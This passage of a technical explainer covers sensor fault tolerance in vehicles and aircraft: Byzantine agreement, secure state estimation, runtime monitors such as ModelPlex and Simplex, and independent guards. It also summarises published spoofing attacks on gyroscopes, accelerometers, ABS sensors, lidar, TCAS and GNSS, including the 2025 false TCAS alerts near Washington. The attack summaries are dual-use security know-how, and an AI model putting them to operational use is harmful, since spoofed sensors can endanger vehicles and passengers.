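In general, agreement despite f Byzantine faults takes at least 3f + 1 participants. If a method worked with 3f participants, three computers could each simulate f of them and solve the case that the table shows to be impossible. The bound assumes that a faulty computer can misreport what it received. Digital signatures prevent this, so fewer participants are enough when they are used.

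Agreement does not make the distance true. If the rangefinder itself is stuck at 60 m, four healthy computers will agree on 60 m.

### Approximate agreement

Exact agreement takes extra messages, but a controller may only need its computers to produce nearly the same value. The Brooks–Iyengar algorithm combines Marzullo's idea with an exchange of readings. Each computer finds the regions that at least n − f intervals cover, then averages their midpoints, weighting each midpoint by the number of intervals that cover its region.

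Suppose the three good intervals are again [3, 5], [4, 6] and [4.5, 5.5], and the faulty sensor sends [20, 22] to one computer and [4.8, 6.8] to another. The first computer keeps only the region from 4.5 to 5 and outputs 4.75. The second has three regions:

- 4.5 to 4.8, which three intervals cover
- 4.8 to 5, which four cover
- 5 to 5.5, which three cover

Its weighted average is (3 × 4.65 + 4 × 4.9 + 3 × 5.25)/10 = 4.93. The two computers' estimates differ by 0.18. If the computers used the midpoints of Marzullo's intervals, 4.75 and 5.0, their estimates would differ by 0.25.

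*On Precision Bound of Distributed Fault Tolerant Sensor Fusion Algorithms* (Ao, Wang and colleagues, 2015) compares Byzantine agreement, Marzullo's method and Brooks–Iyengar by their precision, meaning the largest disagreement between computers that faulty inputs can introduce. Because this measures only how close the computers' results are to each other, good precision does not show that the results are close to the true value.

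Some newer methods assume more about the faults. The practical algorithms in *Optimal Fault-Tolerant Data Fusion in Sensor Networks* (2022) assume that the faulty sensors are a random selection and that each sends independent readings to every computer. These assumptions may suit scattered random failures, but two vanes that freeze in the same water violate both.

### Using motion to find false readings

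The methods so far combine readings of one quantity at one moment. A moving system provides further evidence, because its measurements must be consistent over time. If a car's rangefinders show the distance to a stationary obstacle falling by 20 m every second while its speedometer reads 5 m/s, either the rangefinders or the speedometer must be wrong.

Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, worked out how many corrupted sensors this evidence can correct. They use a linear model:

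x(t + 1) = A x(t),  y(t) = C x(t) + e(t)

The matrix A describes how the state changes, and C describes what each of the p sensors measures. The vector e(t) contains the false part of each reading, which is zero for an uncorrupted sensor and arbitrary for a corrupted one. An attacker may corrupt up to q sensors, and this set does not change over time.

A system is observable if its sensor readings over time determine its state. Fawzi and colleagues prove that software can always recover the true state with up to q faulty sensors if and only if the system stays observable after the removal of any 2q sensors. Equivalently, any difference between two possible states must eventually appear in the readings of more than 2q sensors.

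If only 2q sensors respond to the difference between states 1 and 2, no software can reliably tell the states apart when an attacker may control q of them. When the true state is 1, the attacker can make q sensors report what they would report in state 2. The readings are then the same as if the true state were 2 and the attacker had made the other q sensors report what they would report in state 1. If at least 2q + 1 sensors respond, at least one would have to be uncompromised under both explanations, but its readings can match only one of the two states.

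This condition depends on both how many sensors there are and what they measure. For example, the state of a car travelling at constant speed can consist of its distance and speed.

| Sensors | Sensors that respond to a change in distance alone | Corrupted sensors it can correct |
|---|---|---|
| Three rangefinders | 3 | 1 |
| Three rangefinders and one speedometer | 3 | 1 |
| Two rangefinders and two speedometers | 2 | 0 |

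In the last case, one corrupted rangefinder can always read 15 m too long. Both rangefinders then show the distance falling at the right speed, so the speedometers cannot be used to tell which distance is correct.

The number of correctable sensors is always below p/2. Fawzi and colleagues show that almost all linear systems reach the largest whole number below p/2, which is 1 for four sensors. "Almost all" means roughly that a system with randomly chosen matrices reaches this maximum with probability 1. Engineers do not choose matrices at random, however. A speedometer's reading does not depend on position, for example, so its matrix entry for position is exactly zero. Such zeros can make a real design an exception, like the car with two rangefinders.

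Recovering the state can also take a lot of computing. The best possible method finds the smallest set of corrupted sensors that would explain the readings, but no efficient general algorithm is known for this problem. Fawzi and colleagues propose a faster method that minimises the total size of the errors instead of the number of corrupted sensors, though it may correct fewer of them.

### Adding ordinary noise

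The theorem assumes that uncorrupted sensors give exact readings. Real sensors have noise, so a small false signal can pass as noise, and software can at best determine that the state lies within some region.

Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Safety Filter*, calculate such regions for drones. They assume that at most s sensors are corrupted and that noise in any reading is at most d_max. The program considers every group of p − s sensors, because at least one such group is entirely honest. For each group it finds the state that fits the recent readings best, and discards the group if even that state would require noise above d_max. The states that could explain a remaining group's readings lie within a distance

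‖A‖ˡ (d_max + d) / m

of the best fit. Here d is the smallest noise level that explains the group's readings, l is the number of time steps the program looks back, and m measures how strongly the sensors respond to a change in the state. For a single constant distance that the sensors measure directly, the other factors are 1 and the radius is at most 2d_max. Weak or indirect measurements make m small and the region large.

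Tan and colleagues require only that the system stay observable after losing any s sensors. Fawzi and colleagues require it to stay observable after losing any 2s, which leaves a single possible state when there is no noise. Under the weaker condition, several separate regions of possible states may remain, and the controller has to choose a command that is safe in all of them.

This is enough for the car with two rangefinders. Suppose they read 60 m and 45 m, one may be corrupted, and noise is at most 2 m. If the readings are otherwise steady, the distance is between 58 and 62 m or between 43 and 47 m. The car can brake when the nearer interval reaches 40 m and stop in time, whichever sensor is correct.

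The approach fails if one region requires a left turn and the other a right turn. The safety theorem assumes that a safe command always exists, and Tan and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard to verify and that some attacks make it impossible. In tests that had to keep a drone inside a boundary, the software commanded zero velocity when it found no safe command, but an airliner cannot stop in midair.

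*Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025) shows that the state with the most votes may be one the attacker invented, so choosing it does not solve the problem either. The paper's method keeps every state with enough votes and rejects a combination only if more than s sensors disagree with it. *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* (2025) works out when estimates from different groups of sensors can agree on the same false state.

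Proofs about controllers usually need a single bound ε on the estimation error. *Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks* (2026) calls an estimator "attack-robust" if its largest error under attack stays within the bound for normal operation, and studies when estimators have this property. With such an estimator, a controller proved safe for the normal error bound needs no extra margin for the attacks in the model.

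### Where the number f comes from

Each of these theorems relies on a limit on the number of faults rather than on trust in a particular sensor. The table uses f for this limit.

| Method | What it needs to tolerate f faults | What the theorem guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 2f + 1 sensors | Output lies between two good readings |
| Marzullo's interval | 3f + 1 sensors for the stronger width limit | Output contains the true value and is no wider than some correct sensor's interval |
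| Byzantine agreement | 3f + 1 computers | Healthy computers use the same value |
| Exact state recovery | More than 2f sensors respond to any change in the state | Software finds the true state |
| Recovery with noise | System is observable without any f sensors | True state lies in one of a finite number of regions |

Assuming that at most f sensors are wrong is usually a much weaker premise than trusting one sensor, but it is still a premise about the physical world. Marzullo tells designers to use sensors that fail independently. His containment proof doesn't require independence, because it depends only on how many sensors are wrong, but independence is a reason to believe that number will stay low. If one cause can disable two sensors, f must be at least 2.

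Raising f is not always practical. For the three sensors, two of which had frozen, f = 2 gives an output of [3, 13]. This interval contains the true value of 12 but is too wide to be much use to a controller.

A different kind of sensor can help more. Marzullo notes that a sensor need not measure the quantity directly, and that software could derive a temperature from a pressure gauge. He also proposes a "model sensor" that calculates a train's position from its starting point and the commands sent to it. Suppose such a sensor adds the interval [10, 14] to the good sensor's [11, 13] and the two frozen intervals. With f still set to 1, a value must now lie in at least three of the four intervals. No value does, so the output is empty, and the software can detect that more sensors have failed than its designers allowed for.

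## How runtime monitors check sensor assumptions

A runtime monitor is a program that checks, while a system is running, for readings that could not occur if every sensor were working. An empty fused interval, for example, shows that an assumption about the sensors is false. Nobody can prove before a flight that no vane will freeze, but a monitor may detect the fault when it happens. It can refute an assumption about a sensor but cannot confirm one, because a wrong reading may look normal.

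### Range and rate checks

A range check rejects values that the measured quantity cannot plausibly have, such as the angle of attack (AoA) of about 75 degrees on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. The same check would probably have missed the Lion Air fault, because a vane that reads 21 degrees too high in a normal climb shows perhaps 25 degrees. A stalling aircraft can reach that angle, so a stall-warning system has to accept such readings to be useful.

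A rate check rejects readings that change too fast. Suppose the braking car takes a reading every 0.1 seconds. At 20 m/s it gets 2 m closer between readings, and the errors of two readings can differ by up to 4 m, so the reading may fall by up to 6 m or rise by up to 2 m. The check rejects a jump from 60 m to 90 m but always accepts a reading stuck at 60 m, because a change of zero is within the limits.

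### The residual test

A residual is the difference between a measurement y and the value ŷ that the software predicted from a model and earlier or other measurements. The software divides it by its expected standard deviation σ and raises an alarm if the result exceeds a threshold k:

|y − ŷ| / σ > k

The residual's variance σ² is the sum of the prediction variance and the sensor noise variance. For example, if the predicted angle of attack has a variance of 0.1 square degrees and the vane's noise has a variance of 0.9, then σ is 1 degree. With several sensors, the software combines their squared residuals, allowing for correlations, and compares the total with a single threshold.

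The table assumes one check per second, σ = 1 degree and independent, normally distributed errors.

| Threshold k | Average time between false alarms | Smallest bias that one check detects 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 minutes | 5.3° |
| 4 | 4.4 hours | 6.3° |
| 5 | 20 days | 7.3° |

Noise can partly hide a bias, so the last column is 2.3 degrees above the threshold. The 20-day figure is probably optimistic, since real sensors tend to produce large errors more often than a normal distribution predicts.

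Averaging makes the test more sensitive. The mean of 25 residuals has a standard deviation of 0.2 degrees, so with k = 4 the test detects a bias of 1.3 degrees. But collecting them takes 25 seconds, and the first MCAS activation on Lion Air flight 610 lasted about 10 seconds. Averaging also does little to reduce errors that persist from one reading to the next.

Slow drift is harder to catch because the prediction often depends on the sensor under test. A Kalman filter with the variances above moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new reading. If the vane drifts by 0.01 degrees per second while the true angle stays constant, the residual settles at 0.01/0.1 = 0.1 degrees. After ten minutes the vane is wrong by 6 degrees and the estimate by about 5.9, but the average residual is still a tenth of σ. An attacker can imitate such a drift.

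### Calculating the angle of attack without a vane

A runtime monitor can check a sensor's reading against a prediction from instruments that would not share its fault. Engineers call this analytic redundancy because a calculation replaces an extra sensor. For example, when the wings are level and there is no vertical wind, an aircraft's angle of attack is its pitch angle minus its flight-path angle, the angle at which it climbs or descends.

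Suppose an aircraft has a pitch of 10 degrees, a true airspeed of 250 knots (422 ft/s) and a climb rate of 2,500 ft per minute (41.7 ft/s). The sine of its flight-path angle is 41.7/422, so that angle is 5.7 degrees. Subtracting it from the pitch gives an angle of attack of 4.3 degrees. A vane with the Lion Air bias would read 25.3 degrees. The residual is 21 degrees, far above any threshold in the table.

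Software can also estimate the angle of attack from lift. It calculates the lift from accelerometer readings and the aircraft's weight, then finds the angle that would produce that lift at the current airspeed and flap setting. An error in the assumed weight therefore causes an error in the estimated angle.

Vertical wind limits the accuracy of the first method. In a steady updraft of 1,000 ft per minute, the true angle in the example is 2.3 degrees higher than the calculated one, so the monitor needs a threshold that tolerates such differences.

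The calculation also depends partly on the vane, because the air-data unit uses the vane's angle to correct the airspeed. On flight 610, the captain's airspeed was at one point about 5 per cent below the first officer's. An error of that size changes the calculated angle in the example by only 0.3 degrees, so this dependence would not have hidden a bias in the vane.

A calculated angle of attack gives a two-vane aircraft like the 737 MAX a third value to compare. It helps less if the software gives it the same weight as each vane. On an Airbus with two frozen vanes and one good one, the frozen vanes can outvote the good one, and adding the calculated angle as an equal vote would only produce a tie. The designer would have to give the calculated angle more weight than a single vane, on the grounds that water freezing in the vanes does not affect it.

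### Satellite navigation and its protection level

Satellite-navigation receivers on aircraft routinely run residual tests as part of receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM). A receiver needs its distances from four satellites to calculate its three position coordinates and its clock error. With a fifth satellite, it has more measurements than unknowns, so it can calculate residuals and detect that one distance is wrong. A sixth usually lets it identify and exclude the faulty satellite.

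The receiver also calculates a protection level, a distance that its position error should have only a stated, very small probability of exceeding without an alert. Like the last column of the residual table, it describes how large an error could go undetected. The protection level varies with the satellites' positions, because when they are bunched together in one part of the sky, a small error in the measured distance to one satellite can cause a large error in position.

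Each type of operation has an alert limit, and the receiver may support the operation only while the protection level is below it. For the most demanding approaches that use satellite corrections from a ground network, which go down to 200 ft, the limits are 40 m horizontally and 35 m vertically. The probability that an error exceeds these limits without a warning within about six seconds must be no more than 2 in 10 million per approach. If the protection level is too high, the crew has to use another kind of approach, even if the position is accurate.

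A proof about a controller could use the protection level, recalculated throughout the flight, as its error bound ε. The guarantee would be statistical and would depend on how well the assumed errors match the real ones. Traditional RAIM also assumes that only one satellite is faulty at a time. Several false distances that agree with one another can leave the residuals small.

### Deriving a monitor from the proof

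The designer of a residual test chooses what to compare. Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, derive the comparison from the safety proof, so that the monitor covers every condition the proof needs. Their example is a water tank that must not overflow. A controller sets the flow f, up to 1 litre per second in or out, at least once every h seconds. With x for the water level before a cycle, x⁺ for the level after it, t for the time elapsed and m for the maximum level, the monitor checks that

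−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/h,  x⁺ = x + f·t,  x ≥ 0,  x⁺ ≥ 0,  0 ≤ t ≤ h

Suppose the tank holds 10 litres and contains 9.5, and h is 1 second. The first condition allows an inflow of at most 0.5 litres per second. ModelPlex produces three kinds of monitor, which react to different problems:

- A controller monitor checks the command. If the controller asks for 0.8 litres per second, the monitor substitutes a safe command before the valves move.
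- A model monitor checks what happened. If the controller asks for 0.5 and the gauge shows 9.8 litres a second later instead of 10, the second condition fails. A real monitor allows some slack here.
- A prediction monitor checks what could happen. If the valve may admit 0.1 litres per second more than commanded, an inflow of 0.5 could raise the level to 10.1 litres, so the monitor rejects it.

A monitor that only watches for an overflow would detect it too late to prevent it. The proof that the fallback keeps the tank safe also requires a limit on how far the real tank can deviate from the model.

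When the gauge shows 9.8 litres, the monitor cannot distinguish a leaking tank from a faulty gauge. It may also react too late. If the gauge always reads 1 litre too low, the bias cancels when the monitor compares successive readings, and the reported values satisfy every other condition as the tank fills. The controller keeps filling the tank after it is full, because the gauge shows only 9 litres, and the water overflows. The second condition fails only at that point, when the gauge stops rising while water is still flowing in.

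Other work has verified that the program that runs matches the monitor's formula. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) used three theorem provers to generate verified controllers and monitors, which they tested on robot hardware. With the software verified, safety depends on whether the physical environment matches its model, and the monitors check this from sensor readings.

### Monitors that allow for sensor error

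A monitor that treats every reading as exact would raise constant false alarms. In *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, Mitsch and Platzer (2018) therefore have the monitor check whether some true value within Δ of each reading could explain what it observes.

In the simpler version, the monitor compares only the latest two readings. For the braking car, this gives the same limits as the rate check above, so a stuck rangefinder passes. After n checks, the proven bound on the difference between the true value and the model's value is 2Δ(n + 1). With Δ = 2 m and ten checks per second, this bound reaches 44 m after one second, which is more than the car's stopping distance.

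The better monitor keeps an interval of possible true values. At each step, it shifts the interval by the distance travelled and keeps only the part that agrees with the new reading. The table shows the result when the rangefinder sticks at 60 m.

| Time since the reading stuck | True distance | Distances that fit all the readings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 60 m | 58 to 62 m |
| 0.1 s | 58 m | 58 to 60 m |
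| 0.2 s | 56 m | 58 m only |
| 0.3 s | 54 m | None |

The monitor raises an alarm after 0.3 seconds. If the car then brakes, it stops 14 m before the obstacle. Without a monitor, the car hit the obstacle at full speed.

This works because the monitor has the car's exact speed. Suppose it has to allow for a speed error of 0.5 m/s, and the rangefinder's error grows by 0.4 m every second for 10 seconds. The readings are consistent with a car travelling slightly more slowly, so the monitor raises no alarm. When the reading falls to 42 m, the true distance is 38 m, and the car hits the obstacle at about 4.5 m/s.

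The safety theorems for both versions assume that sensor error never exceeds Δ. Mitsch and Platzer rely on sensor fusion to detect faults and correct outliers so that this assumption holds. An alarm is therefore evidence that the car or a sensor has departed from the model, but the absence of an alarm implies safety only if the sensors are working.

### Robots that know their location only roughly

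The controller can also allow for error itself. The earlier formula from Mitsch and colleagues covered a robot near a stationary obstacle. They also proved a version for obstacles that move at up to a speed V, with an explicit error Δ in the robot's measured location. The robot may accelerate or choose a new path only if the measured distance exceeds

v²/2b + Vv/b + (A/b + 1)(AT²/2 + T(v + V)) + Δ

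Suppose a robot is moving at 1 m/s, can brake and accelerate at up to 1 m/s², and reacts within 0.05 seconds. If its measurements are exact, it needs 0.60 m of clearance from a stationary obstacle, or 1.70 m if the obstacle can also move at 1 m/s. With the moving obstacle, a location error of 0.1 m raises the clearance to 1.80 m. If the location is exact but the measured speed is off by 0.1 m/s, the robot needs 1.92 m.

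The theorem establishes passive safety, which means that the robot is stationary if a collision happens, though an obstacle can still run into it.

The proof with uncertain speed still assumes one exact measurement. The model lets the robot turn on the spot only when its true speed, rather than its measured speed, is zero. Mitsch and colleagues argue that a robot should still know when it has stopped. This is reasonable for most robots, but it is a trusted-sensor assumption.

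ModelPlex also derives a monitor for the version without sensor error. The monitor checks that no obstacle appears to move faster than V and that the robot accelerates only when the measured distance allows it. Braking is always permitted and does not require knowing where the obstacle is.

### Switching to a simple controller

The Simplex architecture applies the same idea to controllers that are too complex to verify. The complex controller normally runs the system, with a simple, trusted controller as backup. A decision program switches to the backup before the system reaches a state where the backup could no longer keep it safe.

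In the car, the complex controller might be a neural network and the simple one a program that only brakes. If the decision program runs every 0.1 seconds, it has to switch when the reading falls to 44 m. That allows 40 m for stopping, 2 m for sensor error and 2 m for the distance travelled before the next check.

*ModelPlex* places its monitors in the same arrangement. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) explains that, unlike Simplex monitors, ModelPlex monitors are proved correct, are derived from verified models, and cover the whole model as well as the controls.

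If the rangefinder sticks at 60 m, the Simplex car never switches away from the neural network, because the decision program reads the same rangefinder. A ModelPlex monitor may detect that the distance has stopped falling, but it also relies only on the readings. Both methods protect well against a bad controller, but they can at most show that a bad sensor's readings do not fit the model.

### What to do after an alarm

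Detecting a fault helps only if the system has something safer to do. The fallbacks differ mainly in what they still depend on.

| Fallback | What it depends on | A case where this failed |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the last good value | The true value changing little until good data return | On Qantas 72, the computers accepted a spike when the hold ended |
| Switch off functions that need the value | The system being safe without them | On Air France 447, the stall protection was gone when the crew needed it |
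| Use other sensors | The others being healthy and the software choosing correctly | On the Malaysia Airlines 777, the software brought back a failed accelerometer |
| Hand control to a person | The person understanding the problem in time | The Air France crew did not |

Holding the last measured distance usually works for the shortest time. If the car has 2 m of margin and is travelling at 20 m/s, the margin is gone in 0.1 seconds. Subtracting the distance travelled since that measurement works for much longer. Even if the speedometer is wrong by 5 per cent, the error grows by only 1 m per second, so the margin lasts 2 seconds.

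Switching off a function works well when it is seldom needed, and the redesigned 737 MAX does this with MCAS when the angle-of-attack vanes disagree. It is less suitable for stall protection, because the crew may need help in the same conditions that ice up the probes. Switching to other sensors is usually the best choice if they work on a different principle. Handing control to a person suits slow problems better than fast ones. A car can also brake to a stop, which an airliner cannot do in flight.

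The alarm threshold should also depend on how disruptive the fallback is. With k = 3, false alarms would hand control of the aircraft to its crew about ten times an hour. But the same threshold might be acceptable if the only response is to ignore one of several sensors for a few seconds.

### Guards with their own sensors

In *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (2024), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby argue for separating the safety function from the main system's sensing. They start with self-driving cars, which use machine learning to turn camera and lidar data into a model of the road. Engineers can build a highly assured guard that checks each planned manoeuvre against that model, but the guard then inherits the model's mistakes. In their view, nobody can give strong assurance that a model built by machine learning is accurate.

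They therefore suggest very simple guards that do not use that model, such as automatic emergency braking, which needs only a simple sensor like a radar and control laws based on how vehicles move. Engineers can be highly confident in such a guard when its task is narrow, such as preventing forward collisions on highways below 80 mph. In the braking car, a separate radar could detect the obstacle at 40 m while the main rangefinder still showed 60 m.

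Bloomfield and Rushby also list the guard's drawbacks. It may brake unnecessarily, perhaps when the main system was already planning to steer around the obstacle. It may also brake too hard or cause a rear-end collision, and it does nothing about hazards outside its narrow task.

One proposal for reducing unnecessary braking is an intermediate safety system with its own, simpler machine-learned model. If the main system classifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and plans to drive over it, the emergency guard would detect only an obstruction and brake hard. The intermediate system could detect a possible hazard earlier and make the car change lanes. It does not have to guarantee safety, because its purpose is to make emergency braking rarer. Several guards could cover different situations, such as highways and city traffic, with a selector to activate the right ones. But the selector would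 probably need machine learning too, which would bring back some of the uncertainty that the guards were meant to avoid.

There is a strong case for giving a runtime monitor its own sensor, since a stuck rangefinder cannot affect a monitor that does not read it. However, rain or dirt might affect both sensors at once. Bloomfield and Rushby note that it is hard to show that diverse components benefit any particular system, let alone estimate by how much.

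A guard also depends on trusted sensors, because a false reading can make it act when it shouldn't. The stall protection on Qantas 72 had a narrow task, but a false reading made it help push the nose down in level cruise. A false radar echo could likewise make a car brake hard on a clear highway. Limiting how hard and how long the guard may brake would reduce this danger, but the car would then stop in time for fewer real obstacles.

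## Why spoofed signals defeat a verified controller

A false radar echo may come from a stray reflection or a failing component, but someone can also transmit one on purpose. Spoofing means deliberately giving a sensor or receiver a false but plausible signal. It makes a proof's assumptions about the sensors much harder to defend, because an attacker can look for exactly the errors those assumptions rule out.

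### How an attacker differs from a random fault

An attacker can choose the false value, when it arrives and which sensors receive it, whereas in a random fault all three depend largely on chance.

On Qantas 72, two spikes in one angle-of-attack channel happened to come at an interval that the flight computers mishandled. An attacker who controlled the channel could produce the same pattern on any flight. They could also send an angle of 25 degrees, which a range check has to accept, instead of 75. An attacker who controlled two of the three vanes could outvote the third.

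Some guarantees still hold when an attacker spoofs signals. If a proof covers every error up to ε, it also covers the worst sequence of errors an attacker could devise, as long as none exceeds ε. Marzullo's interval still contains the true value if the attacker controls at most f sensors.

Probabilistic guarantees are more fragile. A satellite-navigation receiver's protection level depends on how often large errors occur naturally, and those frequencies do not account for deliberate transmissions. An attacker can make a one-in-ten-million error happen on every approach.

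*Cyber-Physical Attacks in Power Networks* (2011) treats genuine failures as a special case of attacks. A method that withstands every attack on a given set of sensors therefore withstands any fault in them, but a method that withstands every fault may still fail under attack.

### Sound, magnetism and laser light

Small drones keep their balance with gyroscopes that contain tiny vibrating structures. Sound at the right pitch can make these structures resonate, so the gyroscope reports rotation that is not happening. Son, Shin and colleagues tested 15 types of gyroscope in *Rocking Drones with Intentional Sound Noise on Gyroscopic Sensors* (2015) and found that seven resonated. The spread of their readings grew by up to 31 times.

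The researchers then attached a small speaker to each of two drones, 10 cm above the gyroscope. One drone lost control and crashed in all 20 trials. Its flight software passed the gyroscope readings to the control algorithm without checking or filtering them. A proof that this algorithm correctly computed rotor speeds from those readings would still have been valid during every crash.

The other drone kept flying. Its gyroscope resonated only on the vertical axis, and a magnetometer also measured rotation about that axis. The speaker's position limits how well these results apply to an attacker on the ground. Son and colleagues calculated that a much more powerful source could work from about 37 m, but they derived that distance from indoor measurements and did not test it on a flying drone.

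It is easier to disrupt a sensor's output than to control it. In *WALNUT* (2017), Trippel, Weisse and colleagues controlled the output of accelerometers. According to Electronics360's *MEMS Accelerometers May Be Vulnerable To Sound Wave Attacks* (2017), they played a video containing certain tones on a phone and made its accelerometer produce a signal that spelled the word "WALNUT". They also added false steps to a fitness tracker's count.

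These demonstrations do not show that an attacker could steer a vehicle. In *Injected and Delivered* (2018), Tu, Lin and colleagues point out that earlier work had ignored small drifts in the rate at which real devices sample their sensors. As a result, few attacks had achieved effective control over inertial sensors inside real systems. They study how to overcome such obstacles.

Other attacks manipulate the physical quantity that the sensor measures. Anti-lock brakes measure each wheel's speed with a magnetic sensor. *Non-invasive Spoofing Attacks for Anti-lock Braking Systems* (2013) describes a device that Shoukry, Martin and colleagues built to cancel the wheel's magnetic signal and substitute another, so that the braking system reports a speed the attacker chooses. They tested it with industrial sensors and speed decoders. The device has to be close to the wheel sensor, but it needs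 no access to the car's software.

Lidar measures distance by timing laser pulses, and a receiver can mistake an attacker's pulse for an echo. In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019), Cao, Xiao and colleagues found that simply adding false points did not fool a self-driving system's neural network. When they optimised the pattern of points, the network detected a nonexistent obstacle close ahead in about 75 per cent of attempts.

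### False aircraft in the collision-avoidance system

TCAS is harder to spoof than ADS-B. To forge an ADS-B broadcast, an attacker only has to send a false position. TCAS times each transponder reply to find the range, so a forged reply must also arrive at the right moment. One earlier attempt was more than a thousand times too slow.

*On a Collision Course* (Longo, Strohmeier and colleagues, 2024) reports the first working radio attacks on TCAS, which made a certified unit inside a shielded enclosure display aircraft that did not exist. In 25 runs with a simulated approaching aircraft, the median error between the intended and displayed distance was about 125 m. In 200 trials with a stationary false aircraft placed very close, the unit issued a resolution advisory within 20 seconds.

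With Longo and colleagues' equipment, the attacker could be up to 4.2 km from the victim. An airliner at 950 km/h covers that distance in about 16 seconds, from which they estimate a success rate of about 80 per cent. This estimate fits real flights poorly, because an airliner cruising at 35,000 ft is more than 10 km above any transmitter on the ground, and therefore out of range, while one near an airport flies more slowly and stays in range longer.

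The attack would also be harder outside the laboratory, where other transmitters share the frequency and the attacker would need a powerful signal and precise knowledge of the aircraft's position and motion.

The newer ACAS X logic is also vulnerable to spoofed signals. Longo and colleagues cite simulations by Smith and colleagues in which attacks on ACAS X succeeded in 44 to 79 per cent of cases and moved the aircraft by 590 ft on average. Proofs about the ACAS Xu networks do not protect against such attacks, because the proven properties hold whether the intruder is real or spoofed.

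The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) responded in January 2025. CISA's *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) II* (2025) describes two weaknesses:

- False aircraft can appear on the display and may trigger resolution advisories. CISA listed no available mitigation.
- On aircraft with older transponders, someone impersonating a ground station can switch resolution advisories off. A newer transponder or an upgrade to ACAS X fixes this.

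CISA judged both weaknesses unlikely to be exploited outside a laboratory, because an attack needs very specific conditions. It knew of no public case.

Less than six weeks later, on 1 March 2025, crews approaching Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport began receiving alerts about an aircraft that nobody could see. The alerts continued for about three hours. A letter from two members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) reports ten resolution advisories and three aborted landings, and says that the FAA traced the alerts to a Secret Service counter-drone system operating outside its agreed limits.

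Officials have given conflicting accounts. Shepardson (2025) reported in *Secret Service, Navy Counter-Drone Technology Testing Led to Faulty Cockpit Alerts* that the FAA and Senator Ted Cruz blamed testing by both the Secret Service and the Navy. The Secret Service denied involvement, according to Flying's *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts*.

*Unknown Target* (Longo, Ratto and colleagues, 2026) disputes CISA's assessment and argues that a ground transmitter was creating a false aircraft. The paper analyses 110 messages that the affected airliners broadcast during the alerts. All but four gave the intruder's altitude as 2,300 ft, and its median distance was only 0.2 nautical miles. The distances measured from different airliners would have pointed to one location if the intruder had been stationary, but they did not, so it seemed to move along with each airliner in turn.

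That pattern is hard to explain as random noise or a fault in one aircraft. Longo and colleagues also reproduced the likely method in a laboratory, making a transmitter appear 1.9 km closer than it was. But their evidence cannot establish intent, and a badly configured government system remains the most likely source. CISA may still be right that hostile attacks are unlikely, but its description of the problem as confined to the laboratory looks much weaker, because false traffic reached airliners in service and their crews broke off landings.

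### How often airliners lose or receive false positions

Interference with satellite navigation is already routine. Jamming drowns out the satellites' weak signals, so the receiver can no longer calculate its position. Spoofing replaces them with fake signals, so the receiver calculates a false position, sometimes without any warning in the cockpit.

IATA, the airlines' trade association, collects data recorded aboard its members' aircraft. Its *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) gives these rates of signal loss.

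| Year | GPS losses per 1,000 flights |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 28.1 |
| 2022 | 30.9 |
| 2023 | 39.9 |
| 2024 | 56.1 |
| 2025 (provisional) | 57.1 |

Between August 2021 and December 2025, the programme recorded about 1.5 million signal losses in 30.7 million flights. These figures mostly reflect jamming, because a receiver that locks on to counterfeit signals may never register a loss. IATA is still developing a separate measure for spoofing.

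The available figures for spoofing itself come from incident reports and are less reliable. Engineering News' *IATA highlights current significant threats to civil aviation* gives an increase of 193 per cent between 2023 and 2025, against 67 per cent for jamming. A year earlier, IATA's director general had put the increase in spoofing between 2023 and 2024 at 500 per cent, according to Nigerian NewsDirect (2025). If both figures are right, spoofing fell by about half in 2025, but the gap could also exist because IATA counted the reports differently or later revised them.

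India has required airlines to report all GNSS disruptions since November 2023. GPS World's *IATA sounds alarm over rising GNSS interference* reports that its aviation ministry counted 1,951 cases in the following two years. European regulators say interference is worst around conflict zones, the eastern Mediterranean, the Middle East, the Baltic and the Arctic. IATA considers military forces the largest source of deliberate interference.

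A false position spreads because many aircraft systems use the same receivers:

- **Terrain warning:** The system compares the aircraft's position with a stored map. With the wrong position, it may order the crew to pull up over flat ground or stay silent near a mountain.
- **Surveillance:** ADS-B broadcasts the false position to controllers and nearby aircraft.
- **Collision avoidance:** IATA lists the loss of TCAS among the possible effects.
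- **Communication:** Text messaging between pilots and controllers relies on GPS time and can fail.
- **Landing:** The crew may lose satellite-guided approaches and the system that warns of a runway overrun.

The effects can outlast the interference. In a sample of about 370,000 flights, IATA found that receivers often needed more than 30 minutes to recover.

Spoofing is a problem for an assume-guarantee proof because it is a common cause of failure. Two receivers on the same aircraft pick up the same counterfeit signals and report the same false position. One attack can also violate the assumptions of separate proofs for navigation, terrain warning and surveillance.

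### What verified software kept out

The US defence research agency DARPA tested how far proofs about software can protect a vehicle. Its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) began in 2012 and rebuilt the software of several vehicles, including a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird helicopter. The design centred on seL4, a small operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof that its code meets its specification. The kernel keeps programs in separate compartments, so a program in one cannot alter the memory of another without permission.

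According to widely published accounts, attackers could easily take over the original vehicles. A team of professional hackers then spent six weeks attacking the rebuilt Little Bird. They had far more access than a real attacker could expect, including control of a compartment that ran unverified software. They could disrupt that compartment but could not reach the flight controls.

Many remote takeovers begin with a malformed message that makes a program overwrite its own memory. A proof about the program can rule out this kind of error for every possible message, including those no tester thought of.

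A spoofed GPS signal can mislead the controller without any software error. The message is well formed, the receiver decodes it correctly, and the kernel delivers the resulting position unaltered to the right program. The helicopter flies to the wrong place even though every theorem about the software still holds. HACMS protected the path from the measurement y to the command u, but it could not prove that y matched the true state x.

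The programme's researchers knew about this gap. One group, at the University of Pennsylvania, worked on secure state estimation, which can recover the system's state when only a limited number of sensors are corrupt.

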